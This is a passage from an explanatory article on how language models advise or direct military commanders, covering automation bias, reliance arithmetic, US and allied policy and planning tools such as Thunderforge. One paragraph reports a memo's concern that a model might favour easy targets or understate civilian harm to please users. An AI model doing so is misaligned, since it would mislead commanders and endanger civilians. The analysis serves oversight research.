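# Advisory and Directive Roles for Language Models in Military Decision Support

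## What advisory and directive roles are

A decision support system is software that processes information to help a person decide but has no formal authority to make the decision. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. More recently they have added large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to written requests. Military staffs now use these models to analyse missions, draft and compare plans, and propose targets, while doctrine assigns the decision to a human commander.

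How much the commander decides in practice depends on the model's role. In an advisory role, the model's output is one input among several, and the human can decline it without any special burden. In a directive role, the output specifies an action that goes ahead unless a human intervenes, or that a human must justify departing from.

### One river crossing, six roles

Suppose a brigade of several thousand soldiers has to cross a river before tomorrow morning and could cross at a north, centre or south site. The staff, the officers who plan for the commander, will develop one or more courses of action, which are candidate plans that they compare and put to the commander. A language model with access to the brigade's reports could take at least six roles in this work.

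| Role | What the model produces | What the humans still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe | A summary of current, depth and bank conditions at each site | Develop plans, compare, choose, order |
| List options | Three outline crossing plans with timings | Compare, choose, order |
| Rank | The three plans in order of expected losses | Check the order, choose, order |
| Recommend | "Cross at the centre site" | Accept or refuse, then order |
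| Draft the order | A complete order for the centre site, ready to sign | Edit, sign or discard |
| Act unless vetoed | An order that goes out at 0200 by default | Notice a mistake and stop the order in time |

Ladders of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Its ten-level scale ran from a human doing everything to a computer acting on its own. The scale became very influential, more so than Sheridan expected. Its obvious weakness is that a single scale implies that every gain in automation reduces the human's control. A model that reads four hundred engineer reports overnight takes over a lot of work and may leave the commander with more control than before.

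Only "act unless vetoed" is directive by design. For the other roles, the label depends on how the headquarters uses the output, and a commander may have formal authority to decline a recommendation but little practical ability to do so. Suppose the brigade's tool is labelled "advisory" and recommends the centre site. The staff has worked up only that plan, because the model drafted it in four minutes and each alternative would take officers three hours. The commander has forty minutes. She is formally free to order a crossing in the north, but there is no plan for one. The tool fails the test for an advisory role because declining its recommendation now has serious consequences, even though no rule obliges her to accept it.

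A rule can have the same effect more openly. If standing instructions require officers to give a written reason for departing from the model's ranking but not for accepting it, the ranking is directive under the definition above, regardless of its label in the manual. Conversely, officers who cancel automatic orders nine times in ten have kept the decision, even though the design looks like full delegation.

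### Four stages of automation

The ladder mixes different kinds of work, which a later framework separates. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it.

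In the river crossing, gathering means collecting drone images, gauge readings and reconnaissance reports. Analysis turns them into estimates, such as how many hours engineers need to bridge the centre site. Selection means listing, ranking and recommending options. Action means issuing the order and moving the bridging equipment. A brigade could sensibly automate nearly all of the gathering and none of the selection, but a one-dimensional scale describes that arrangement badly.

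Separating the stages doesn't completely shield the commander's decision from the model's influence. If the model's summary leaves out a usable ford, the ford never becomes an option, though the commander still chooses freely among the remaining options. The summary isn't directive in the sense used here, because it names no action, but it can still determine the outcome. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made the related point that automation in general changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

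### What a language model changes

Older military decision aids usually did one job and produced one kind of output. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission in which operators had six seconds to mark each detected target as "enemy" or "unknown". In some conditions, an automatic target recognition system supported this task. The designers had fixed the system's role before the mission began.

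A language model lets users ask questions and get answers in ordinary language. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) gives an early account of this from a planning exercise at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. A volunteer team from the company Scale AI loaded doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence into an experimental model. Student planners then typed in questions, such as what a joint blockade means and how a particular country uses its diesel submarines, and followed up on the answers. They also used the model to form hypotheses and refine their own courses of action. Tadross worked for Scale AI, and the article does not measure whether the plans improved, so it is useful mainly as a description of how officers can use a model to query a body of documents.

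Because the interface is a conversation, the user's request sets the model's role. The model gives a description when asked "What do we know about the far bank at the centre site?", a recommendation when asked "Which site should we use?", and a draft order when told to "write that up". One officer can move from description to draft order in ten minutes without changing software or asking permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in a report on decision support for commanders that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

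The officer can also ask the model for reasons. The model generates these as it generates the recommendation, by producing text that fits the request, so they may not reflect how it reached the recommendation. CSET's report lists fabricated justifications among the hazards of language models, along with confident errors and a tendency to make users accept wrong recommendations. Some reasons are still useful because the staff can check them. For example, an engineer can test whether the far bank is too soft for tanks, though nobody can confirm before morning that the enemy commander expects a crossing in the north.

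### Errors of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. A commander commits the first kind by ordering a river crossing on a model's recommendation when a photograph on the table shows that the far bank has collapsed. Staff commit the second kind if the river is rising and nobody reads the gauge because no warning has appeared. Conversational models may make omission errors more likely, since a model that only answers questions will not mention the water level unless somebody asks or a designer has built in an alarm.

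Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the older research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of an automated system, which occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Their evidence predates language models, but staff in a headquarters under pressure also have many competing tasks. The finding about teams is a concern because the military usually guards against error by having a second person check the work.

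The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Human follows the advice | Human rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion, if habitual) |
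| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (a commission error) | Appropriate reliance |

Trust does not appear in any of these cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. An officer may distrust a tool and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

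Filling in the table for a real headquarters requires knowing what the staff favoured before they saw the model's recommendation. If they already favoured the centre site and the model recommends it, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore sorts cases by the person's initial decision, whether the advice was correct, and whether the person then switched. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability of going with the AI when human and AI disagree. A staff that opens the tool before writing down its own view will lack the information needed to measure its reliance later.

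### The arithmetic of following advice

Take a choice between two sites, one of which is better. An officer working alone picks the better site 70% of the time and the aid picks it 85% of the time. Assume their errors are independent, so that a case which fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. Over 1,000 such decisions:

- both are right in 595 (0.70 × 0.85);
- the officer is wrong and the aid right in 255 (0.30 × 0.85);
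- the officer is right and the aid wrong in 105 (0.70 × 0.15);
- both are wrong in 45 (0.30 × 0.15).

With only two options, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the officer and the aid disagree in 360 cases and agree in the rest. Suppose the officer changes her mind only when they disagree. Let *a* be the rate at which she switches to correct advice and *b* the rate at which she switches to wrong advice. Then

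final accuracy = 0.595 + 0.255*a* + 0.105(1 − *b*).

| How the officer handles disagreement | *a* | *b* | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never follows the aid | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Switches at random half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.5% |
| Always follows the aid | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| Follows selectively | 0.8 | 0.2 | 88.3% |
| Follows only correct advice | 1 | 0 | 95.5% |

An officer who cannot tell good advice from bad switches at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad, so the formula simplifies to 0.70 + 0.15*a*. As she trusts the machine more, her accuracy rises from 70% to at most 85%. On accuracy alone, letting her decide is therefore no better than ordering her to follow the machine.

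The selective officer follows the aid in 225 of the 360 disagreements, or 62.5%. Someone who followed it as often but at random would reach 79.4% accuracy. The two differ by almost nine points even though they rely on the aid equally, which is why telling good advice from bad matters more than the amount of trust. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

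However, an officer's discrimination has to be fairly good before it beats obedience. In the river example, an officer who rejects a fifth of the correct advice must also reject about half of the wrong advice to match the 85% she would get by always following. Many people do worse than that. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accuracy formula and estimates the switching rates from ten civilian datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In the river example, those rates (*a* = 0.34, *b* = 0.20) give 76.6% accuracy, more than eight points below always following.

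Berger and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts using signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people tell signal from noise. The first part is discrimination, written *d′*, which grows with the gap between the two switching rates. The second is response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice. People in their datasets discriminated poorly and, on the whole, leaned towards rejecting advice. Which part matters more depends on the gap in skill between people and the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so taking more advice would have helped a great deal. When judging the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, so only much better discrimination could have produced a large gain.

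Guo and colleagues drew a similar distinction using a different method. They compared real participants with an ideal decision-maker, and measured separately the loss from following the AI too much or too little and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. They then reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions. The original investigators had suspected that explanations made participants rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but correcting how often they followed it would have helped them very little, because nearly all the loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations.

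Getting people to follow an AI more often is easier than improving their judgement, and the result can look like better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. But people with the fullest display followed the AI more often when it was right (77.4% of those cases against 67.8%) and caught fewer of its mistakes (35.4% against 43.8%). An evaluator who looked only at final accuracy would have recorded this as an improvement in human oversight. Every group would have made more correct decisions by accepting every AI verdict.

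Planning complicates reliance calculations in two ways. First, officers and models that learned from the same doctrine will tend to make the same mistakes, so they will disagree less often and a careful officer will have fewer chances to correct an error. Second, courses of action are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applied reliance measures to language-model advice, allowed for this in a numerical estimation task by counting a switch to a less wrong answer as good reliance. A commander who replaces a poor plan with the model's mediocre one also gains something, though no one may ever know how much.

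The case for obedience also depends on the aid being right 85% of the time. In war nobody can be sure of that, and CSET's report warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Suppose the aid's accuracy falls to 60% against an unfamiliar enemy while the officer's stays at 70%. Always following the aid now gives 60% accuracy, which is 25 points lower than before and worse than ignoring it. The selective officer's accuracy falls from 88.3% to 78.8% if she keeps the same switching rates.

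## Who decides under military doctrine and policy

Military doctrine gives the decision to the commander even when a decision aid is more accurate than she is. Command rests on legal authority and accountability for the result, and an aid does not gain either by being more accurate.

### The commander and the staff

In the US Army, an officer holds command by virtue of rank or assignment. She can delegate authority to subordinates but stays responsible for everything her unit does or fails to do. Joint Publication 5-0, which covers planning across the services, and Field Manual 5-0, the Army's planning manual, both divide the work between the staff and the commander. The staff studies the mission, develops courses of action, compares them and recommends one. The commander can approve it, change it, or reject every option and have the staff develop new ones.

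A staff recommendation such as "Cross at the centre site" is already prescriptive output, and commanders have long experience of rejecting such advice. The recommendation reads the same whether a major or a model wrote it, but the commander has different means of judging a model's advice.

Army staffs already use a simple matrix to score each course of action against weighted criteria. Army manuals caution that the scores rest on subjective judgement and give only a partial basis for choosing. Suppose the staff scores the centre site 3 for speed and 1 for surprise, and the north site 1 for speed and 3 for surprise. The centre site wins 7 to 5 if speed counts double, and the north site wins 7 to 5 if surprise does. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely determines the choice, but the commander can see the weights and change them. A language model's recommendation of the centre site also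 gives speed more weight than surprise, but nobody has recorded how much more. If the commander asks for a matrix, the model may produce one that merely fits the answer it has already given.

A human staff also contains people who disagree. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many planners with different expertise who act as checks on one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. In the brigade, the engineer may think the far bank is too soft while the intelligence officer thinks the north is too well defended. If both drafted their estimates with the same model, any agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

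An engineer who misjudges the bank has to explain herself and may lose her post. A model faces no such consequence, so the officer who forwards its recommendation has to answer for it. This requires no change to doctrine, because the commander still receives the text as a staff recommendation. But the commander may not know that a model wrote it, and she needs to know that to decide how hard to question it.

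### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on machines and lethal force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. (A Pentagon directive is a standing policy document; the term is unrelated to directive roles.) The policy's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment".

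The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive permits such weapons, but in most cases senior officials must review them before development and again before fielding. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who went further than the directive's text, describing it as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

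Little of this applies to a language model that proposes targets or plans. The policy covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system comes closest to decision support. Such a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may draw the operator's attention to potential targets and prioritize selected ones, provided the operator still decides which to select. The policy therefore covers target-ranking software built into a missile launcher, but it appears not to cover the same software on a headquarters laptop when an officer radios the coordinates to the launcher.

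Suppose a model lists six positions for the enemy guns that cover the river, an officer approves all six within a minute, and guided rockets hit them. The rockets are at most semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. The definition doesn't depend on how the officer chose the targets, so a headquarters can leave most of the judgement to the model without making the weapon any more autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, but that would require a new definition.

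For weapons, the policy requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must make clear which actions they perform and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. These rules would be sensible for a planning tool too. Even for weapons, though, they don't specify whether a screen should show "strike" or "possible rocket launcher", or whether "94%" should appear beside it. In the policy, override means deactivating a function or, with a supervised autonomous weapon, stopping an engagement. The policy has no rule on declining a piece of advice, which is a different act.

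The department's 2020 AI ethical principles apply to its AI capabilities generally, including planning models. Personnel must exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they use AI. The principles also require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. A general-purpose model does not fit this requirement well, because its role changes with each request and testing its summaries reveals little about how well it writes orders.

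### Revision and legislation in 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the most recent update of Directive 3000.09. CSIS reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days, by early September, and to review the policy every year. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

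Targeting doctrine may have moved further. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, an explainer on a software company's website, relays a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a new edition of the doctrine in April without releasing it. On this account, commanders supervise AI-generated target recommendations and can veto them, instead of approving each engagement in advance. That would give AI a directive role by design. However, the account is second-hand, the document is unpublished, and the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance to NOTUS that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions".

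Congress has taken up the question in the annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions as they stood in mid-October 2026, when the full House had passed its bill but only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Neither had become law by early December, and the final act may drop or rewrite any of the provisions below.

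The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises the House provision as an order to update policy, including Directive 3000.09, for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The wording quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine names operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendation. Clark called this a "big change".

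The "materially influence" test depends on what a system does in practice, whatever its label. A model that leaves a usable ford out of a summary could well meet the test, even though the summary recommends nothing. The provision is much vaguer about what should happen once a system meets the test. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a legal analysis of the bills, lists the topics the new policy must cover, including human responsibility, auditability, testing, training and human intervention, but the Pentagon would write the actual rules.

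The Senate committee's bill is more prescriptive but concentrates on weapons and AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, section 1647 requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They must be able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force, ensure that it is lawful, and understand the operational context. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, each with a required level of human judgement. The bill also forbids autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, though NOTUS noted that the text does not detail what that judgement would involve. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, with an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly to stop the military from eliminating human involvement in the kill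 chain.

One training rule in the Senate bill comes close to a right to decline advice, since personnel would learn to question, override or disengage the outputs of military AI. This training would be useful, but it would not give the commander at the river a second plan.

Several Senate bills preceded the committee's text, and some of their details bear more closely on reliance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a human for further review, the closest provision in any of the bills to a rule about confidence. It only works if the system can detect its own uncertainty. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on autonomous lethal force only if the system's error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. That comparison leaves out how humans and the system perform together. A bill from Kelly and Senator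 Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study when AI improves human performance and when it degrades it. Of these proposals, this one is the most likely to produce evidence about reliance because it requires measuring it.

Laws already in force do less. The previous year's defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's commentary on the act. It also requires reports to Congress on waivers of Directive 3000.09, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A planning tool that never needed approval under the directive doesn't need a waiver either, so Congress will not learn about it from these reports.

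### Allied policies and international texts

America's allies use similar formulas. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, compares them. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a related defence ministry document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The article calls the formulas "siblings", and the same body of law underlies them all.

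Australia published a defence AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. The article argues that nobody has turned these requirements into a standard a commander can apply. It imagines an Australian officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's model, and who asks her legal adviser whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool, which limits how much a national policy on human judgement can help.

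The author offers five draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each aloud. In another, a legal officer asks whether evidence the unit holds independently of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The second looks more valuable because it makes someone check other evidence, such as a photograph. Hearing a confidence score of 0.94 read aloud doesn't help the commander judge whether it is right. Another procedure requires a second authority to approve riskier strikes, although Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

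Israel's position is known mainly from its replies to criticism. After press reports in April 2024 about Lavender, a system used in Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF also said such systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", according to The Cove. The IDF is claiming an advisory role for these systems, but its statement contains no standard for how they word their output or display confidence, or for what an analyst must do before disagreeing, so outsiders can't test the claim against how units used Lavender.

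The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024. It applies to military AI generally and is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence suggests that training alone is a weak remedy for that bias.

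A group of governmental experts at the United Nations has negotiated draft texts on autonomous weapons that include instructions for states to mitigate automation bias. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, criticised the global debate, including the expert group's discussions, for concentrating on the "tail end of the targeting process" and neglecting the systems that advise people earlier on. It is rather odd that the UN drafts address automation bias for weapons that may act with no further human input but leave out tools whose whole purpose is to give people output to follow.

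| Text | Reaches decision support? | Rule on wording or displayed confidence | Rule on overriding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | None | Deactivating functions; stopping supervised weapons |
| House bill | Yes, including planning | None; Pentagon to write the policy | "Human intervention", without detail |
| Senate committee bill | AI used in targeting | None | Training to question, override or disengage |
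| British formula | Yes, as AI in general | None | Oversight, without detail |
| NATO principles | Yes, as AI in general | None | Disengaging systems that misbehave |
| Australian policy | Yes, as AI in general | No operational standard yet | No operational standard yet |
| Political Declaration | Yes, as AI in general | None | Disengaging systems that misbehave |
| UN drafts | No, weapons only | None | Human control over the weapon |

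### Is command responsibility enough?

Some officials see no need for separate rules on decision support. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Military leaders also distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*.

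There is a good case for this view. Commanders have always acted on advice they could not verify in time, from scouts, informers and allied headquarters, and armies did not need a separate code for each. A commander who will answer for the outcome has reason to learn which sources to trust. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated in six months. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours legislative oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions promptly as the tools improve. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official tasked with the last update of Directive 3000.09, trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons, but he would still welcome a law that puts humans at the centre of decisions to use force.

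The fullest opposing case is in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that policymakers have neglected these tools because they wrongly presume that a system preserves human judgement if it shapes the use of force without carrying it out. A tool that combines the intelligence, ranks the targets and pairs each with a munition has structured the decision before any human takes part. They add that the model itself might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over ones that matter, or to understate civilian harm because its users would prefer a low figure. Researchers have observed failures of these kinds in experiments with advanced models, but the memo presents the military versions only as plausible and documents no cases.

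Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations:

- **Accountability.** Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. Name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or lethal-force recommendations, require careful human review of each such target at every stage, keep readable records of the model's reasoning, and make legal reviews mandatory.
- **Research.** Pay for more testing, including under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation, and for defences against tampering.
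- **Acquisition.** Buy only systems that meet common standards of reliability and monitorability, possibly including a faithful record of their reasoning.
- **Training.** Teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these systems fail.

The Pentagon's current pace of AI adoption strengthens the argument for acquisition standards. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not in statute. A testing standard that exists only as department policy is thus easier to set aside than one Congress has enacted. NSPM-11 made assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it.

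Command responsibility settles who answers for a decision afterwards. Just Security, which favors stronger safeguards, accepts that existing law clearly holds people responsible whether or not they used AI. But the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. If the army issued the tool, trained her on it and gave her forty minutes, following its recommendation will usually look reasonable. A bad recommendation can then kill people without anyone being at fault, and the prospect of blame will not have made anyone check it. The critics have the stronger argument on this point. The law of war and the ethical principles still apply, so the gap is limited to the lack of a binding standard for the conditions in which a person receives the advice and can refuse it.

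The memo's remedies fill only part of that gap. Careful review of every target helps if the reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets mostly could not. Just Security asks how much time, information and independence operators would need to validate hundreds of recommendations, and finds that the bills do not specify this. A record of the model's reasoning helps investigators only if it is faithful, and an army would need a way to test that before signing a contract. The memo's sample target list shows a confidence level beside each entry, but none of the memo's recommendations covers how to display confidence or phrase the advice.

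These rules also fit planning less well than targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include ranked courses of action among the outputs that current policy doesn't cover, yet their accountability rule applies to engagements and their review rule to targets. The brigade commander is already the named person accountable for the crossing. To help her, a standard would have to address something more mundane, such as whether the staff must work up a second plan before it opens the model's first.

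## Language-model planning tools that armed forces have bought

Four US programmes give language models to people who plan or approve operations: Thunderforge, the Maven Smart System, Agent Network and GenAI.mil. Most public information about them comes from press releases, vendors and officials, and it covers the purpose of each tool more fully than how headquarters use it. The last column of the table therefore lists the roles each tool could play, using the six roles from the river crossing.

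| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it | Who approves | Possible roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thunderforge | Plans, reports, logistics data, simulation results | Critiques, draft plans, simulated courses of action | Planners at the Pacific and European commands | Staff review drafts; commander decides | Describe to recommend |
| Maven Smart System | Sensor feeds, intelligence, documents, positions of forces | Marked targets, summaries, ranked weapons, courses of action | Analysts, operators, commanders | Analysts validate labels; a user orders the strike | Describe to recommend |
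| Agent Network | Intelligence and operational systems, scanned continuously | Options, including targets | Commanders | Commander | List options, perhaps rank |
| GenAI.mil | Typed requests and unclassified files | Summaries, drafts, other text | Whoever asked | The user, then whoever signs | Whatever the user requests |

For the use of force, the public descriptions stop short of the sixth role, "act unless vetoed".

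### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology firms, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for large-scale military planning. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), Scale and Microsoft would supply language models, and the arms company Anduril would supply its data-sharing software, Lattice. The first users would be the U.S. military headquarters for the Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) reported that the unit did not disclose the contract's value.

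Planning a major operation requires facts such as where potential targets are, which units are ready and how much weight each bridge can bear. Much of this information sits in old, incompatible computer systems, and staff officers spend hundreds of hours assembling it. Breaking Defense expected Thunderforge's language models mainly to pull key details out of written reports and draft planning documents for officers to review. The system would also run wargames of alternative courses of action. In *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Scale AI promised agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) "always under human oversight", but did not explain what the overseer would see or have to do.

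Later accounts describe two rather different roles for Thunderforge. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which excerpts an IEEE Spectrum article, describes agents that criticise war plans and flag weaknesses human planners have overlooked. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Pacific command tried some of the tools in June 2025 during Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Such criticism is close to the "describe" role and requires an existing human plan. If a brigade's staff has planned a crossing in the north, the model might flag the approach road as unable to carry bridging trucks. An engineer can check the road, and the staff still has its own plan.

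Scale AI wrote *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) to persuade NATO and European Union countries to adopt such systems. The paper describes the second role, option pre-selection, in which the model chooses which options reach the human. Agents would run thousands of simulations under varied conditions and give planners "optimal, pre-validated" courses of action. Planners who receive three plans out of several thousand can compare those three, but they can't tell whether the simulator rejected a good river crossing because someone had entered the wrong depth.

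Faster simulation could still give the commander more freedom. Scale AI points out that wargaming is often the first step a staff drops in a crisis, because specialists need days or weeks to run the models. A brigade that could test three plans in an hour would have real alternatives to the centre site, and its commander could reject the model's recommendation much more easily. The benefit depends on whether the staff can choose which plans to simulate.

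The same paper proposes letting agents take reversible actions, such as redirecting surveillance, while a human approves operational tasks and explicitly authorises any strike. However, an agent that sends the only drone to the centre site also determines what the commander will know about the north. An earlier Scale AI post on agentic warfare describes the commander's changing role under the heading "From 'In the Loop' to 'On the Loop'". In common usage, a person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises and steps in when needed. The second arrangement gives the model a role closer to a directive one.

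### Where the 36% figure comes from

The best-known result linked to Thunderforge is that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster with equal or better quality. Mission analysis is the early step in which a staff works out what an order requires and what limits its choices. *Media Monitor* (2026), an item on the Newsroom America website, repeated the claim from Breaking Defense in October 2026. It attributed the result to "independent testing by a leading defense research organization" that used control groups, then described a new eBook from Scale AI.

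Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the eBook's sponsored download page on Defense One, offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". Neither page names the research organisation, gives the number of teams or explains how quality was scored. They also don't specify whether the teams used Thunderforge or another system built on similar agents. Until the test is published, the figure is best treated as Scale AI's claim about its own product.

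The claim is also broader on the download page, where the 36% cut applies to the whole planning process instead of mission analysis alone. If the brigade has eight hours to plan and spends two of them on mission analysis, cutting that step by 36% saves 43 minutes, or 9% of the planning time. Cutting the whole process by 36% would save nearly three hours.

A test at the US Army's staff college, described in the Small Wars Journal, compared 14 students using standard methods with a two-student team that built AI agents on a Palantir platform. With only one team on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the skill of the two students who built the agents. Readers can see this weakness because the article describes the setup, but they can't assess the 36% test in the same way.

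Even a well-documented gain in speed and quality would not show how much a staff relies on the model. If the model's mission analysis is, on average, as good as the staff's, a team that accepts it unread will finish early and score as well as the control group, but so might a team that checks every line quickly. The two teams would differ when the model misreads the order and, for example, puts the enemy's guns on the wrong bank of a river. To tell the teams apart, a tester would need to plant such errors, record what the staff thought before seeing the output, and count how many errors the staff caught.

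Scale's own staff have been more careful elsewhere. In June, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Agentic Warfare* that the Pentagon still has to find out which parts of planning AI improves. The July paper for NATO left operational evidence to later papers in the series.

### The Maven Smart System

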